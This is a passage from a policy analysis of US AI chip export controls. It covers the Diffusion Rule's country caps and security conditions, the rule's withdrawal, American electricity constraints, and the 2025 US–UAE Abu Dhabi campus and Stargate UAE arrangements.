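BIS set the caps for national VEUs about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. Several of these companies could operate in one country, each with its own allocation, if their government had an arrangement with the United States.

### The 7% limit and a 5 GW campus

An American universal VEU also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. But for a large Gulf campus, the 7% limit mattered most. Suppose that an American cloud company owns 4 million H100s worldwide. Its limits would be:

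- outside the United States: 50%, or 2 million
- in all capped countries together: 25%, or 1 million
- in the UAE alone: 7%, or 280,000

At 1.5 to 2.0 kW each, 280,000 H100s need 420 to 560 MW of site power, which is as much as a large data centre uses but only 8 to 11% of a 5 GW campus. To fill the campus on its own, the company would need a fleet drawing about 71 GW worldwide (5 ÷ 0.07), assuming it used the same mix of chips everywhere. That is more than fifty times the power of New Carlisle, the largest data centre operating in November 2026.

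Nine to twelve companies with fleets this size could together have filled the campus, but there were probably not that many in 2025. Each company's limit would have risen as its fleet grew, but it would have had to add 93 chips elsewhere for every 7 it added in the UAE.

The 7% limit applied to chips that a company owned, not chips that it rented. An American company could therefore have rented extra capacity from an Emirati owner without using up its own share. The Emirati owner would have needed national VEU status, with a cap of 320,000 H100s in 2027, or about 480 to 640 MW. If someone else operated the chips, the operator would have needed VEU status too. A campus of several gigawatts was therefore possible in principle, but it would have needed many owners, each approved by BIS.

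### Frontier training and security

The rule also introduced the first US export controls on AI models. It required a licence to export a model's weights if the developer had not published them and training had taken at least 10²⁶ operations. A VEU needed BIS's permission to train such a model in a capped country, or to rent chips to a company based in one for that purpose. It could still let customers in capped countries use finished models.

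The chip caps alone would not have prevented this training. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If a country put its basic allocation of 50,000 into a single cluster and ran them at 40% of that speed, it could reach the threshold in about two months:

10²⁶ ÷ (50,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 5.1 million seconds

BIS was presumably counting on frontier training runs to use well over 10²⁶ operations by the time a country had received all its chips. It noted that leading developers were increasing the scale of their training several-fold each year.

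BIS listed the security conditions for VEUs in a supplement to the regulations, and they were much more specific than those of 2024. An accredited outside assessor had to certify every year that the data centre met standards in line with FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest baseline for cloud services that hold unclassified data. The site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time, and the server rooms could have no windows. Operators had to store the weights of the most advanced models on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave them, to make the weights harder to copy. They also had to deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services.

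A VEU also had to stop depending on Chinese suppliers for advanced chips and networking equipment, and to tell BIS about joint ventures with Chinese companies. A foreign VEU and its parent company had to follow the same US restrictions on investing in Chinese technology that applied to Americans. Including the parent might have partly closed the gap that appeared in 2024, when G42's Chinese holdings moved to another company under the same parent.

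If a VEU broke the conditions, BIS could revoke its status in one country or worldwide. Worldwide revocation would be a serious threat to a hyperscaler that planned to build data centres in thirty countries, but would matter much less to an Emirati company that had already filled its only campus with chips.

### The arguments over the rule

The Biden administration's main argument was that companies should train the most advanced models in the United States. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes universal VEU status as a way for trusted companies to expand quickly abroad "while keeping frontier training at home". BIS added that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries with no licence requirement, and that a worldwide requirement would let it see where the chips were going. But it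 acknowledged that American developers might need large clusters abroad to keep their lead, so it let them place up to half of their computing power outside the United States.

The rule would also have made terms more equal and predictable. All capped countries started with the same allocation, and BIS published the figures through 2027 and a dashboard showing how much each country had used. A government could double its allocation by giving security assurances, but promising to invest in America would earn it no extra chips. The common security standard was close to what G42 had asked for. Terms after 2027 were less predictable, because BIS set no figures for those years and planned to review allocations annually.

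Equal allocations looked less fair because countries differ in size. India had the same basic allocation as Malta. Poland, a NATO member that borders uncapped Germany, was in the same group as Saudi Arabia. Fatih Oktay objected in *The Diplomat* that the Framework for AI Diffusion would divide countries into AI "haves" and "have nots" according to their willingness to side with the United States against China.

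The rule also did not give the UAE the clear route to better status that its officials wanted. BIS said that the favoured countries had measures to prevent diversion and a business environment in which firms would use AI to advance shared security interests, but neither criterion set out steps for the UAE to complete. The UAE could get more chips through assurances and VEU status, but would remain in the capped group.

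Critics also worried that the caps would send buyers to China. A Microsoft representative told CSIS that Huawei was exploiting slow American approvals "to the extreme" to win back Emirati officials, one of whom said that the UAE had to get advanced technology from somewhere. But China's chip production was limited, so a country that reached its cap in 2025 would probably have ended up with fewer chips rather than Chinese replacements. The risk would have grown as Chinese production improved, and a country that had already chosen Huawei might have been hard to win back.

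The paperwork was a more immediate problem. An exporter applying for an ordinary licence needed a firm purchase order and generally had only a year to ship. A universal VEU had to notify BIS 180 days before sending chips to a new data centre and 60 days before moving any between countries. BIS estimated that the rule would lead to 800 more submissions, and its standard estimate for completing a licence form was about half an hour. The half-hour figure almost certainly left out the work of collecting the information and the cost of annual security audits.

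### Withdrawal and what followed

The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. That same week, the United States and the UAE announced the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. The campus would have been very hard to fit under the rule's caps, although BIS did not give this as a reason for dropping them.

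BIS promised a replacement but, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*, did not say when it would come or what it would contain. BIS also issued guidance on the risks of using Huawei's Ascend AI chips, on letting Chinese companies train or run models on American chips, and on preventing diversion. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* says the change meant more checks for companies but allowed AI partnerships with countries that the rule would have limited.

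The UAE still needed licences under the 2023 rule, so in practice it went back to case-by-case bargaining. BIS could write any of the abandoned security conditions into a licence, but other buyers could no longer read them in advance or expect the same terms. There was also no longer a published limit on the share of its computing power that an American company could place in one Gulf country. In July 2025, President Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of complete AI packages, from hardware to applications. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (White House, 2025) states that the packages must comply with export controls, so the programme did not replace licensing.

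The Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US trade regulations, still showed the 50% limit in August 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that companies were unsure which parts of the rule remained valid, because some parts restated older BIS guidance. BIS repealed most of the rule only on 19 November 2026, as part of a new rule on renting computing power to Chinese companies. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) confirmed that the agency had never enforced the Diffusion Rule. The repeal removed the worldwide licence requirement and the controls on model weights, but BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule.

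## Why American AI companies look abroad for electricity

The Biden administration wanted companies to train frontier models in the United States, but several analysts doubted that the country could supply the electricity, because American power plants and grid connections take years to build. They argued that companies would put their largest campuses wherever they could get power sooner, so the United States would have to either accept campuses in countries like the UAE or accept a slower AI industry.

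The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, suggested that most AI training might have to happen abroad unless the United States added power faster. It cited Microsoft's investment in G42 and a 5 GW campus that the data-centre company Scala was pitching in Brazil. RAND estimated in *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025) that AI data centres could need another 10 GW in 2025 alone, a widely repeated figure that exceeds Utah's total power capacity. RAND warned that American companies might move AI infrastructure abroad if the bottlenecks at home persisted.

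### How the forecasts have fared

RAND assumed that chip supply would keep growing exponentially and calculated how much power the chips would draw, so its figures estimate the industry's demand for power, not how much capacity would be built. It expected a single training site to need up to 1 GW by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030, according to a passage quoted in TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*.

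S&P Global later reported another forecast that Epoch AI made with EPRI, an American electricity research institute, and Anthropic published its own. *Powering Data* (Prasad, Kim and Wagner, 2026) charts the base case of the International Energy Agency (IEA).

| Forecast | What it covers | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, early 2025 | AI worldwide | 68 GW in 2027, 327 GW in 2030 |
| Epoch AI and EPRI, August 2025 | AI worldwide | 100 GW in 2030 |
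| Epoch AI and EPRI, August 2025 | AI in the United States | More than 50 GW in 2030 |
| Anthropic, mid-2025 | AI in the United States | At least 50 GW in 2028 |
| IEA base case | All data centres worldwide | 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 GW |

So far, growth has been faster than expected. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* put likely AI data-centre demand in 2025 at about 21 GW worldwide, whereas Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives a capacity of about 30 GW by the last quarter of that year. From that level, growth of 50% a year would reach RAND's figure for 2027. The first gigawatt site also came early. New Carlisle in Indiana had passed 1 GW of IT power by November 2026, though it may not use all of that for one training run.

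The figures for 2030 are much less certain. RAND's estimate is three times Epoch's, and even estimates of current demand are hard to reconcile. Epoch and EPRI put American AI demand at only 5 GW in August 2025, but a few months later Epoch counted 30 GW worldwide. Some of the difference may arise because one figure measures the power that sites could draw and the other measures the power they did draw.

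The expected move abroad has mostly not happened. The largest operating site that Epoch AI tracks is in Indiana, and the largest it projects for 2028 is in Wisconsin. In April 2026, OpenAI's Stargate project had 0.3 GW operating in Abilene and six more American sites under construction. Epoch AI expected Stargate's American sites to exceed 9 GW together by 2029. By November, Abilene's capacity had more than doubled. IFP's suggestion that most training might leave the country looks wrong so far, although these sites might have been larger or opened sooner if power had been easier to get.

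### The price of electricity and the cost of waiting

Gulf electricity appeals to American companies mainly because they may be able to get it soon. Its price matters much less. A chip of the GB200 generation needs about 2.5 kW of site power at a big cloud company. Over a year of constant use, that comes to:

2.5 kW × 8,760 hours = 21,900 kWh

A year's electricity for one chip costs about $1,100 at 5 cents per kWh and $2,200 at 10 cents. At the Epoch prices given earlier, the chip's share of the servers and networks costs about $54,000, and its share of the buildings, land and utility works adds $25,000. If the company spreads this $79,000 over five years, it pays almost $16,000 a year before buying any electricity. Cutting the electricity price from 10 cents to 5 would therefore lower the yearly total by only about 6%.

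Over five years, the cheaper electricity would save a company about $5,500 per chip. The company would lose the same amount if the chip and its share of the building sat idle for just over four months. In practice, it would probably delay ordering the chip instead, but then it would lose customers.

A data centre's sales may be worth far more than the equipment that powers it. Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimate that a gigawatt of computing can earn $100 billion a year from selling access to AI models. They estimate that a power plant for it costs about $5 billion, or about 20 days of those sales. SemiAnalysis sells research on this industry, and its revenue figure is what a leading developer can earn, not what a typical data centre does. But even at a tenth of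 that revenue, six months of sales would equal the cost of the plant, so a company in this position will pay a lot for power that arrives a year earlier.

### Why American grid connections are slow

Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) attributes the delay to the grid connection process. Before a new power plant or data centre can connect, the grid operator simulates the network at peak demand, works out which parts would overload and quotes a price for the upgrades. Operators take applicants in order of arrival and charge them very little, so developers file speculative requests, sometimes for the same project in several places. When a developer withdraws one, the operator may have to redo its studies for the projects behind it.

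Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests they have filed since 2000 to connect power plants to the grid. The median plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 but 55 months in 2023. Data centres have a separate queue with a similar backlog. By October 2025, data centres in the area of ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, had asked for 143.5 GW. ERCOT's record for total demand was 85.9 GW, so developers will presumably never build many of these projects.

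The magazine somewhat overstates its case in arguing that the United States has enough electricity and only struggles to deliver it, because some of its own evidence concerns a lack of power plants. PJM, the largest American grid, could not buy enough future generating capacity in 2025 to meet projected demand, and ERCOT forecasts a shortfall in the summer of 2028. McKinsey's *Powering AI* also describes a short-term shortfall as likely, and attributes about three-quarters of expected growth in American electricity demand over the next decade to data centres.

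### Gas, nuclear and solar power in the two countries

American companies can avoid the wait for a grid connection by building a gas plant on site. Engineers call this "behind-the-meter" power because the plant is on the customer's side of the utility meter. When xAI opened its Memphis data centre in 2024, the site could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines.

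Other companies have since copied xAI on a much larger scale. In September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues counted 75 GW of firm equipment orders for behind-the-meter power at AI data centres, including about 20 GW from the second quarter alone. OpenAI was about to open a 1.4 GW campus in Texas with more than five hundred gas engines and no grid connection. But most of the 75 GW was still on order, and Holbrook and colleagues expected on-site plants to power only about 3 GW of American computing capacity by the end of 2026.

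An air permit alone can take a year or more even in the fastest states. Oracle's Project Jupiter has faced pipeline delays, and trouble with permits pushed it to switch to fuel cells, which pollute less. For its second Memphis data centre, xAI put the power plant just across the state line in Mississippi, which let it run turbines for up to 12 months without an air permit. Opponents are challenging that exemption in federal court. Reliability is also a problem, because some projects expect their plants to work only 99 to 99.9% of the time until they get a grid connection, which means between nine hours and almost four days without power each year.

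Generating equipment is also in short supply. Developers who cannot afford deposits on turbines face later delivery dates. Many buyers have turned to piston engines and fuel cells, and the number of manufacturers with large data-centre orders rose from 12 to 22 in a year. A new gas plant in the UAE would need turbines from many of the same companies, so the shortage slows gas projects in both countries.

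The UAE planned to have more power than it needs, and its state-owned utilities can give a favoured campus priority, while most American operators have to wait in a queue. The UAE can therefore connect the first few gigawatts quickly. But the 5.4 GW surplus that PwC expected it to have in 2030 equals only 7% of the behind-the-meter equipment on order in September 2026. Beyond that surplus, the UAE would have to build new plants and wait for equipment like other buyers.

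Neither the United States nor the UAE can build new nuclear plants quickly enough to help power campuses planned for this decade. The UAE started building the first reactor at its Barakah plant in 2012 and brought it into commercial service in 2021. The third reactor at the Vogtle plant in Georgia took from 2013 to 2023. Barakah's four existing reactors do help, because they already supply the Emirati grid.

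Solar power with batteries is quicker to build. In January 2025, the UAE's state-owned energy company Masdar announced a project to supply a steady 1 GW from 5.2 GW of solar panels and 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries, which it aimed to finish in 2027. Texas has also built quickly. According to Works in Progress, maximum solar output on the ERCOT grid rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025, and battery capacity grew from almost nothing to 8.6 GW over a similar period. By Masdar's ratio, panels on that scale could supply nearly 6 GW around the clock if they had enough batteries. The land, the batteries and the lines needed to bring the power to a single campus are a bigger obstacle than the speed of construction.

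### Flexible demand and sites in allied countries

American companies could also get grid power sooner by agreeing to use less of it at busy times. Operators build the grid for a few peak hours a year, and in 2024, 42% of ERCOT's capacity went unused half the time. A Duke University study, summarised in CFR's *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out*, concluded that the existing American system can power massive additions of data centres.

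By May 2026, Texas regulators had approved two arrangements that use this idea. One pairs a 1,099 MW gas plant with a 760 MW data centre in Freestone County. When ERCOT instructs it to, the data centre must reduce its consumption or switch to backup power, and the plant must return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes. This suits training runs that can pause, but a company that has promised customers an answer within seconds would need batteries or generators, though only for short periods.

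The best American sites for AI data centers are limited. RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) examined where hyperscale AI could find enough power by 2030 and rated most of the locations as moderate. The highest-ranked were Stargate and the Pantex nuclear-weapons plant, both in Texas, and a national security campus in Kansas City.

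American companies can also build in Canada and the Nordic countries. BIS has no general licence requirement for AI chips going there, so companies don't first have to negotiate over Huawei equipment or who may enter the building. These sites would weaken the case for the Gulf only if they could supply similar amounts of power as soon as the Gulf can, and there is less evidence about that.

Google planned large data centres in northern Finland. Kaleva's *Trump* (2026) reported that President Trump objected to the plan in September 2026. According to ServerNews' *Дональд Трамп «не рад» плану Google развивать ИИ в Финляндии* (2026), he wrote that Google found it too difficult to get permits in the United States, and that he wanted the company to change its mind. If he described Google's reasons correctly, difficulty getting American permits was pushing the project abroad, though to a close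 ally that needed no export bargain.

### Trump's threat of a tax

On 20 November 2026, Trump told a White House press conference that American companies building AI data centres in other countries would face "a tremendous tax". According to Newsday's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (2026), he said China would otherwise "take all of them", but he did not explain how.

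In *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*, Mollman (2026) reports that Trump singled out the Finnish project and said his administration would not allow it. But he said companies could still build abroad if they paid the tax. He gave no rate, starting date or list of companies, and admitted he had not yet told his officials.

No one appears to have acted on the threat by early December. A new tax would normally need an act of Congress. Export controls would be a quicker way to block a foreign site, but the day before Trump spoke, BIS had repealed the worldwide licence requirement, which would have been the easiest way to stop chips bound for Finland. Trump has more power over Gulf projects, because most buyers there still need licences.

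The threat came at a bad time for US data centres. Voters had shown considerable hostility to their rapid construction in the midterm elections, which went badly for Republicans (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies That Build Them*). Trump urged communities to make developers pay them instead of turning projects away. The Senate had just passed a bipartisan bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines and make data centres pay for the energy and grid upgrades they use. If the House also passes it, the bill could shorten some of the delays described above, but it would not remove local opposition.

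MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) treats the threat to tax American companies that build data centres abroad as a new policy risk for $153 billion of planned Gulf projects. Essaid (2026), in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, suggests that uncertainty about American policy could give regional technology companies an edge. For example, the tax might give American companies a reason to rent space on a campus built and owned by an Emirati company instead of building their own. The same chips might then run in the same country under less American control, even though the policy is meant to keep AI away from China.

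### Who sets the terms

An AI campus needs both chips and power, so each side's bargaining strength depends on what it could do without the other. Suppose an American company has enough GB200 chips for 1 GW of computing, or roughly 480,000. If it also has a powered building ready in Texas, it gains little by sending the chips to Abu Dhabi. The UAE would have to offer something extra, such as investment in America or stricter checks on customers. Chips are then the scarcer input, and the United States can set the terms.

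Suppose that a company's Texas data center will get power a year late and the company has nowhere else to put the chips. By SemiAnalysis's estimate, the delay could cost it as much as $100 billion in sales. Because power would then be scarcer than chips, a host country with a gigawatt ready could ask for a great deal, perhaps a large share of the chips for its own companies or fewer restrictions on who may use them. The American government could still refuse an export licence, but American companies would press it to agree.

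Late 2026 looks more like the first situation, although the shortage of power plainly affects American companies. Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, say that the grid cannot add capacity fast enough, and project that by 2028 more than half of the data-centre capacity added each year will rely on behind-the-meter power. But companies can pay for power plants that bypass the grid. The $5 billion power plant adds about 13% to the $38 billion that Epoch estimates for a gigawatt of computing equipment and its buildings. Companies can also choose among several countries that want their campuses, which limits what any one host can demand.

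The UAE has fewer alternatives. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in October 2026 that the country could become an exporter of intelligence rather than energy (Abigael, 2026, *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*). It cannot do this at scale without advanced chips. Selling a gigawatt of electricity all year at 5 to 10 cents per kWh brings in $440 million to $880 million, less than 1% of what SemiAnalysis thinks the same gigawatt can earn by running AI models. Chinese suppliers could replace some of the chips, but probably not enough for a campus of several gigawatts.

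The UAE can offer money as well as electricity, but its money does not have to go to Gulf sites. CSIS noted in early 2025 that the Emirati investor MGX was one of the four initial equity funders of Stargate in the United States. An American negotiator could therefore welcome Emirati investment and still refuse to send frontier compute to Abu Dhabi.

A strong bargaining position does not guarantee strict terms. American officials also wanted to keep Huawei out of the Gulf and win business for American companies, and they eased the rules for the UAE in July 2026 even though the country still depended on American chips. The UAE's position also improves as chips arrive, because the United States can withhold future shipments much more easily than it can take back chips already running in Abu Dhabi.

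## The Abu Dhabi campus agreement of May 2025

On 15 May 2025, two days after his administration dropped the Diffusion Rule, President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, unveiled a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. They also presented an agreement between their governments, the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. No government had signed the security agreement between Microsoft and G42 a year earlier, but this time the two governments made the promises themselves. Neither published the text, so outsiders know the terms only from official statements and reporters' anonymous sources.

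### What the two governments announced

The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the main official account of the campus, describes a 10-square-mile site that G42 would build, starting with a 1 GW data centre, and operate "in partnership with" several American companies. American hyperscalers would use the campus to serve customers within 2,000 miles, an area with nearly half the world's population. That area includes Iran, so the range indicates where the network would be fast enough, not who may become a customer.

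The Commerce Department described control of the campus in two slightly different ways. It said the computing resources were "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". It did not say who would approve the providers or whether an Emirati company could be among them. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, went further, saying that American companies would operate the data centres and offer "American-managed cloud services" throughout the region. G42 has its own cloud subsidiary, Core42, which might qualify under the first description but not under Lutnick's.

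The UAE promised strict measures to prevent diversion, and both countries promised to improve know-your-customer checks. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE also committed to "further align" its national security regulations with American ones. If, for example, the UAE made it a crime to pass controlled chips to a Chinese military supplier, Emirati police could act against local people and companies that BIS can't easily reach. But the White House didn't say which laws the UAE would change or when.

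Two weeks later, the UAE's ambassador in Washington gave more detail in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025). He described a "Regulated Technology Environment" for approved Emirati organisations that acquire controlled American technology. These organisations would follow physical and computer security protocols, with regular audits, third-party checks and "active oversight" by both governments. He did not name the auditors or explain what would happen to an organisation that failed an audit.

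The UAE also agreed to "invest in, build, or finance" data centres in the United States at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, matching a full 5 GW campus would cost about $190 billion, or 14% of the $1.4 trillion that the UAE had pledged in March 2025 to invest in the United States over ten years. That pledge is hard to take at face value. It averages $140 billion a year, while the White House put all Emirati direct investment in the United States in 2023 at $35 billion. Emirati funds also hold American shares and bonds, which do not count as direct investment, but the gap is still very large.

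The matching commitment is also loose. It is unclear whether the UAE could count the whole gigawatt if an Emirati fund bought a 5% stake in a 1 GW data centre in Texas. If so, the UAE might match the Abu Dhabi campus for a small fraction of $190 billion, perhaps with investments it would have made anyway.

### The reported terms on chips

KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* pointed out that the White House and Commerce statements did not mention giving the UAE more chips. But Daily Caller News Foundation quotes Trump telling business leaders in Abu Dhabi that both governments had agreed on "a path" for the UAE to buy leading American AI chips, though he did not say how many.

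Freifeld's *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips* cites anonymous sources who described a draft agreement. Under the draft they described, the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year from 2025, at least through 2027 and possibly until 2030. G42 would get 20%, or 100,000 a year, and the rest would go to American companies, such as Microsoft and Oracle, that wanted to build data centres in the UAE. For every facility G42 built in the UAE, it would have to build a similar one in the United States, a stricter obligation than the one the White House later announced.

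One of Freifeld's sources said that a working group would later settle the security requirements and define what counted as an advanced chip. Lutnick nevertheless said the agreement contained "strong security guarantees". Both accounts could be accurate if the governments had agreed on principles and left the details for later, but then nobody could yet judge how strong the guarantees were.

*U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025) gave the same annual figures. Its sources put G42's total purchases at the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s, about four times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed it. That multiple makes sense if the comparison is with the rule's 2027 cap for a single validated company, which was about 320,000 H100s, since four times that is 1.28 million.

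The total is harder to reconcile with a deal that ended in 2027. A GB300 does roughly two and a half times as much arithmetic as an H100, so 100,000 GB300s a year for three years would equal about 750,000 H100s. Six years of deliveries, through 2030, would equal about 1.5 million. Either the sources expected the deal to run longer than three years or they expected G42 to receive more powerful chips later.

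The sources said that the terms could still change, and one told Freifeld that opposition inside the US government had grown over the previous day. BIS also still had to license the chips. The first licence for G42's own purchases came six months later and covered far fewer than 100,000 chips. SemiAnalysis's description of the arrangement as a "guaranteed import quota" was therefore too strong.

The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the UAE also agreed to cut AI ties with China in return for American technology. The official statements of May 2025 included a promise to protect American technology from diversion but did not mention Huawei or any other Chinese company.

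### How fast the chips would fill the campus

A chip of the GB200 or GB300 generation needs 2.5 to 3.4 kW of site power, so the reported flow would fill between a quarter and a third of the campus each year:

500,000 × 2.5 to 3.4 kW = 1.25 to 1.7 GW

| Recipient | Chips a year | Site power | Share of a 5 GW campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| American companies | 400,000 | 1.0–1.36 GW | 20–27% |
| G42 | 100,000 | 250–340 MW | 5–7% |
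| Total | 500,000 | 1.25–1.7 GW | 25–34% |

At this rate, the campus would be full in three to four years. The chips reported for 2025 to 2027 would need 3.75 to 5.1 GW, so someone seems to have chosen the number with a campus of about this size in mind. If the deal ran until 2030, the UAE could receive 3 million chips, far more than the campus could hold. However, the draft covered the whole country, so the American companies could have put some of their chips elsewhere.

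Chip deliveries at the reported ceiling in 2025 and 2026 would have needed 2.5 to 3.4 GW of site power, but the partners expected to open only 200 MW of the campus by the end of 2026. In the first years, the speed of construction would therefore have limited the UAE's computing power much more than the ceiling on chips.

### Who does what in Stargate UAE

The first gigawatt of the campus is Stargate UAE, which six companies announced on 22 May 2025. It is named after Stargate, the programme of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank to build AI data centres in the United States. According to *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), on Mohamed bin Zayed's website, G42 builds the cluster, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, Nvidia supplies its GB300 systems, and Cisco provides the network and "zero-trust" security. Zero-trust security checks each user and device at every step,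 including those already inside the network.

SoftBank's role is the least clear. The announcement lists it as a partner but gives it no specific task, and SoftBank's chairman, Masayoshi Son, said only that the company was proud to support the project. SoftBank may be included mainly because it is a partner in the American Stargate.

G42 participates through Khazna, a data-centre builder that also works for Microsoft in the UAE. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) describes Khazna as the developer. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said Stargate UAE would combine Oracle's cloud with Emirati national infrastructure, which suggests Oracle runs the cloud software. OpenAI develops AI models and rents much of its computing power from others, so it is probably the main user as well as a joint operator.

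OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* calls the project the first partnership in OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme to help governments build their own AI capacity. OpenAI said it had developed the agreement in close coordination with the US government. The UAE would invest in Stargate's American sites and become the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide". OpenAI did not explain whether people in the UAE would get a free subscription or just wider access.

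### Who controls Stargate UAE

G42 is responsible for the buildings, but the partners have not announced who owns the chips. The best clue is in the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. It quotes Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, on clusters in the UAE "used and owned by G42". The embassy also writes that Emirati companies and funds are buying American chips. Neither remark is specifically about Stargate UAE, where Oracle might own some or all of the servers that run its cloud.

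Published figures for the partners' investment in the 1 GW cluster differ. IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), a newswire release, puts it at up to $10 billion, while The Straits Times gives $30 billion. At Epoch AI's prices, $10 billion would nearly pay for the buildings, land and utility works but leave nothing for servers, which would cost another $26 billion. The higher figure must include most of the chips. If both figures are right, $10 billion might be the cost of the building work and $30 billion the cost of the whole project.

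All the partners agree that OpenAI and Oracle are the operators of Stargate UAE. It therefore resembles the hypothetical campus described earlier, in which a host-country fund owned the machines and an American company held the administrator accounts. Khazna's staff would presumably look after the power, cooling and building, as happens at many rented data centres, so some Emirati employees would work close to the machines even if they could not log in to them.

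UAE Preferred describes the cluster as dedicated to American companies, in line with Commerce's announcement. But those companies can sell services to others, and Ellison promised to connect "every UAE government agency and commercial institution" to the most advanced models. An American cloud company could be the only formal tenant while Emirati ministries and firms across Asia and Africa used most of the computing power. Control over use therefore depends on how well Oracle and OpenAI check their customers.

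Oracle and OpenAI can cut off a customer by closing its account, and BIS can put pressure on both companies because they are American. The UAE can shut down the whole cluster by cutting its electricity. The "active oversight" by both governments that Al Otaiba described might include a right to order that a customer lose access, but neither government has announced such a right.

According to SemiAnalysis, G42 would use the fifth of the chips reserved for it under the draft in its own cloud and data centres. The Emirati company would then own and operate these chips and choose the customers, and American officials would depend on licence conditions and audits. Lutnick said that American companies would operate the data centres, but that would be true for these chips only if G42 hired an American company to run them.

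### The dispute over the agreement

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, was central to the talks and became the agreement's main public defender. He said in Riyadh that the Biden administration's export controls were "never intended to capture friends, allies, strategic partners". This is wrong about the October 2023 rule, which BIS extended to the UAE and other countries because it feared that China could get chips through intermediaries. He had a stronger case that the policy was no longer wise.

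John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, wanted the safeguards first. "Deals like this require scrutiny and verifiable guardrails," he wrote on X, adding that his committee had raised concerns about G42 a year earlier. Hawkins and colleagues found similar doubts inside the government. Some Pentagon officials doubted that G42 had really broken with China, and other officials questioned sending advanced AI to Gulf states with poor human-rights records.

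Critics in Washington worried that China could obtain chips from the UAE or use them there through the cloud. A source had told Reuters in February 2025 that organised smugglers were moving AI chips to China from several countries, including the UAE. Having an American company operate a large campus is a good safeguard against smuggling. A GB300 system holds 72 chips in one heavy, liquid-cooled rack, and Oracle would notice a missing rack. It is only a partial safeguard against cloud use, because a Chinese customer with a shell company in Dubai would look much like any other customer. It was also unclear in May 2025 whether the Trump administration would stop Chinese companies from training models in these data centres.

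Neither answer covers the chips that G42 would run itself. By Hawkins and colleagues' figures, G42's one-fifth share could match the number of chips planned for a giant Meta data centre in Louisiana, which would put frontier compute under an Emirati operator. Helberg later told Congress that G42 had voluntarily built a system to track the work on its clusters, so that American officials could confirm that nobody was using them illegally. The system directly addresses Moolenaar's demand for something verifiable, but G42 could presumably withdraw it unless BIS made it a licence condition.

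Sacks argued that the United States was "no longer the only game in town" because China was catching up fast, and that the country that built its network of partners fastest would win. The administration likewise said that blanket restrictions could push allies towards Chinese suppliers. This argument was not very convincing for the campus itself in 2025. Given the shortage of Chinese chips that CSIS had described, Huawei could not have supplied enough for one gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, let alone five.

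Sacks's argument works better for the UAE's neighbours. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote in Foreign Policy in July 2025 that Gulf data centres aligned with American firms could outscale China's AI exports to the Middle East, Africa and South Asia. A ministry in Nairobi or Dhaka may need only the computing power of a few hundred chips, which Huawei could supply. A cheap American cloud service from Abu Dhabi would give it an alternative.

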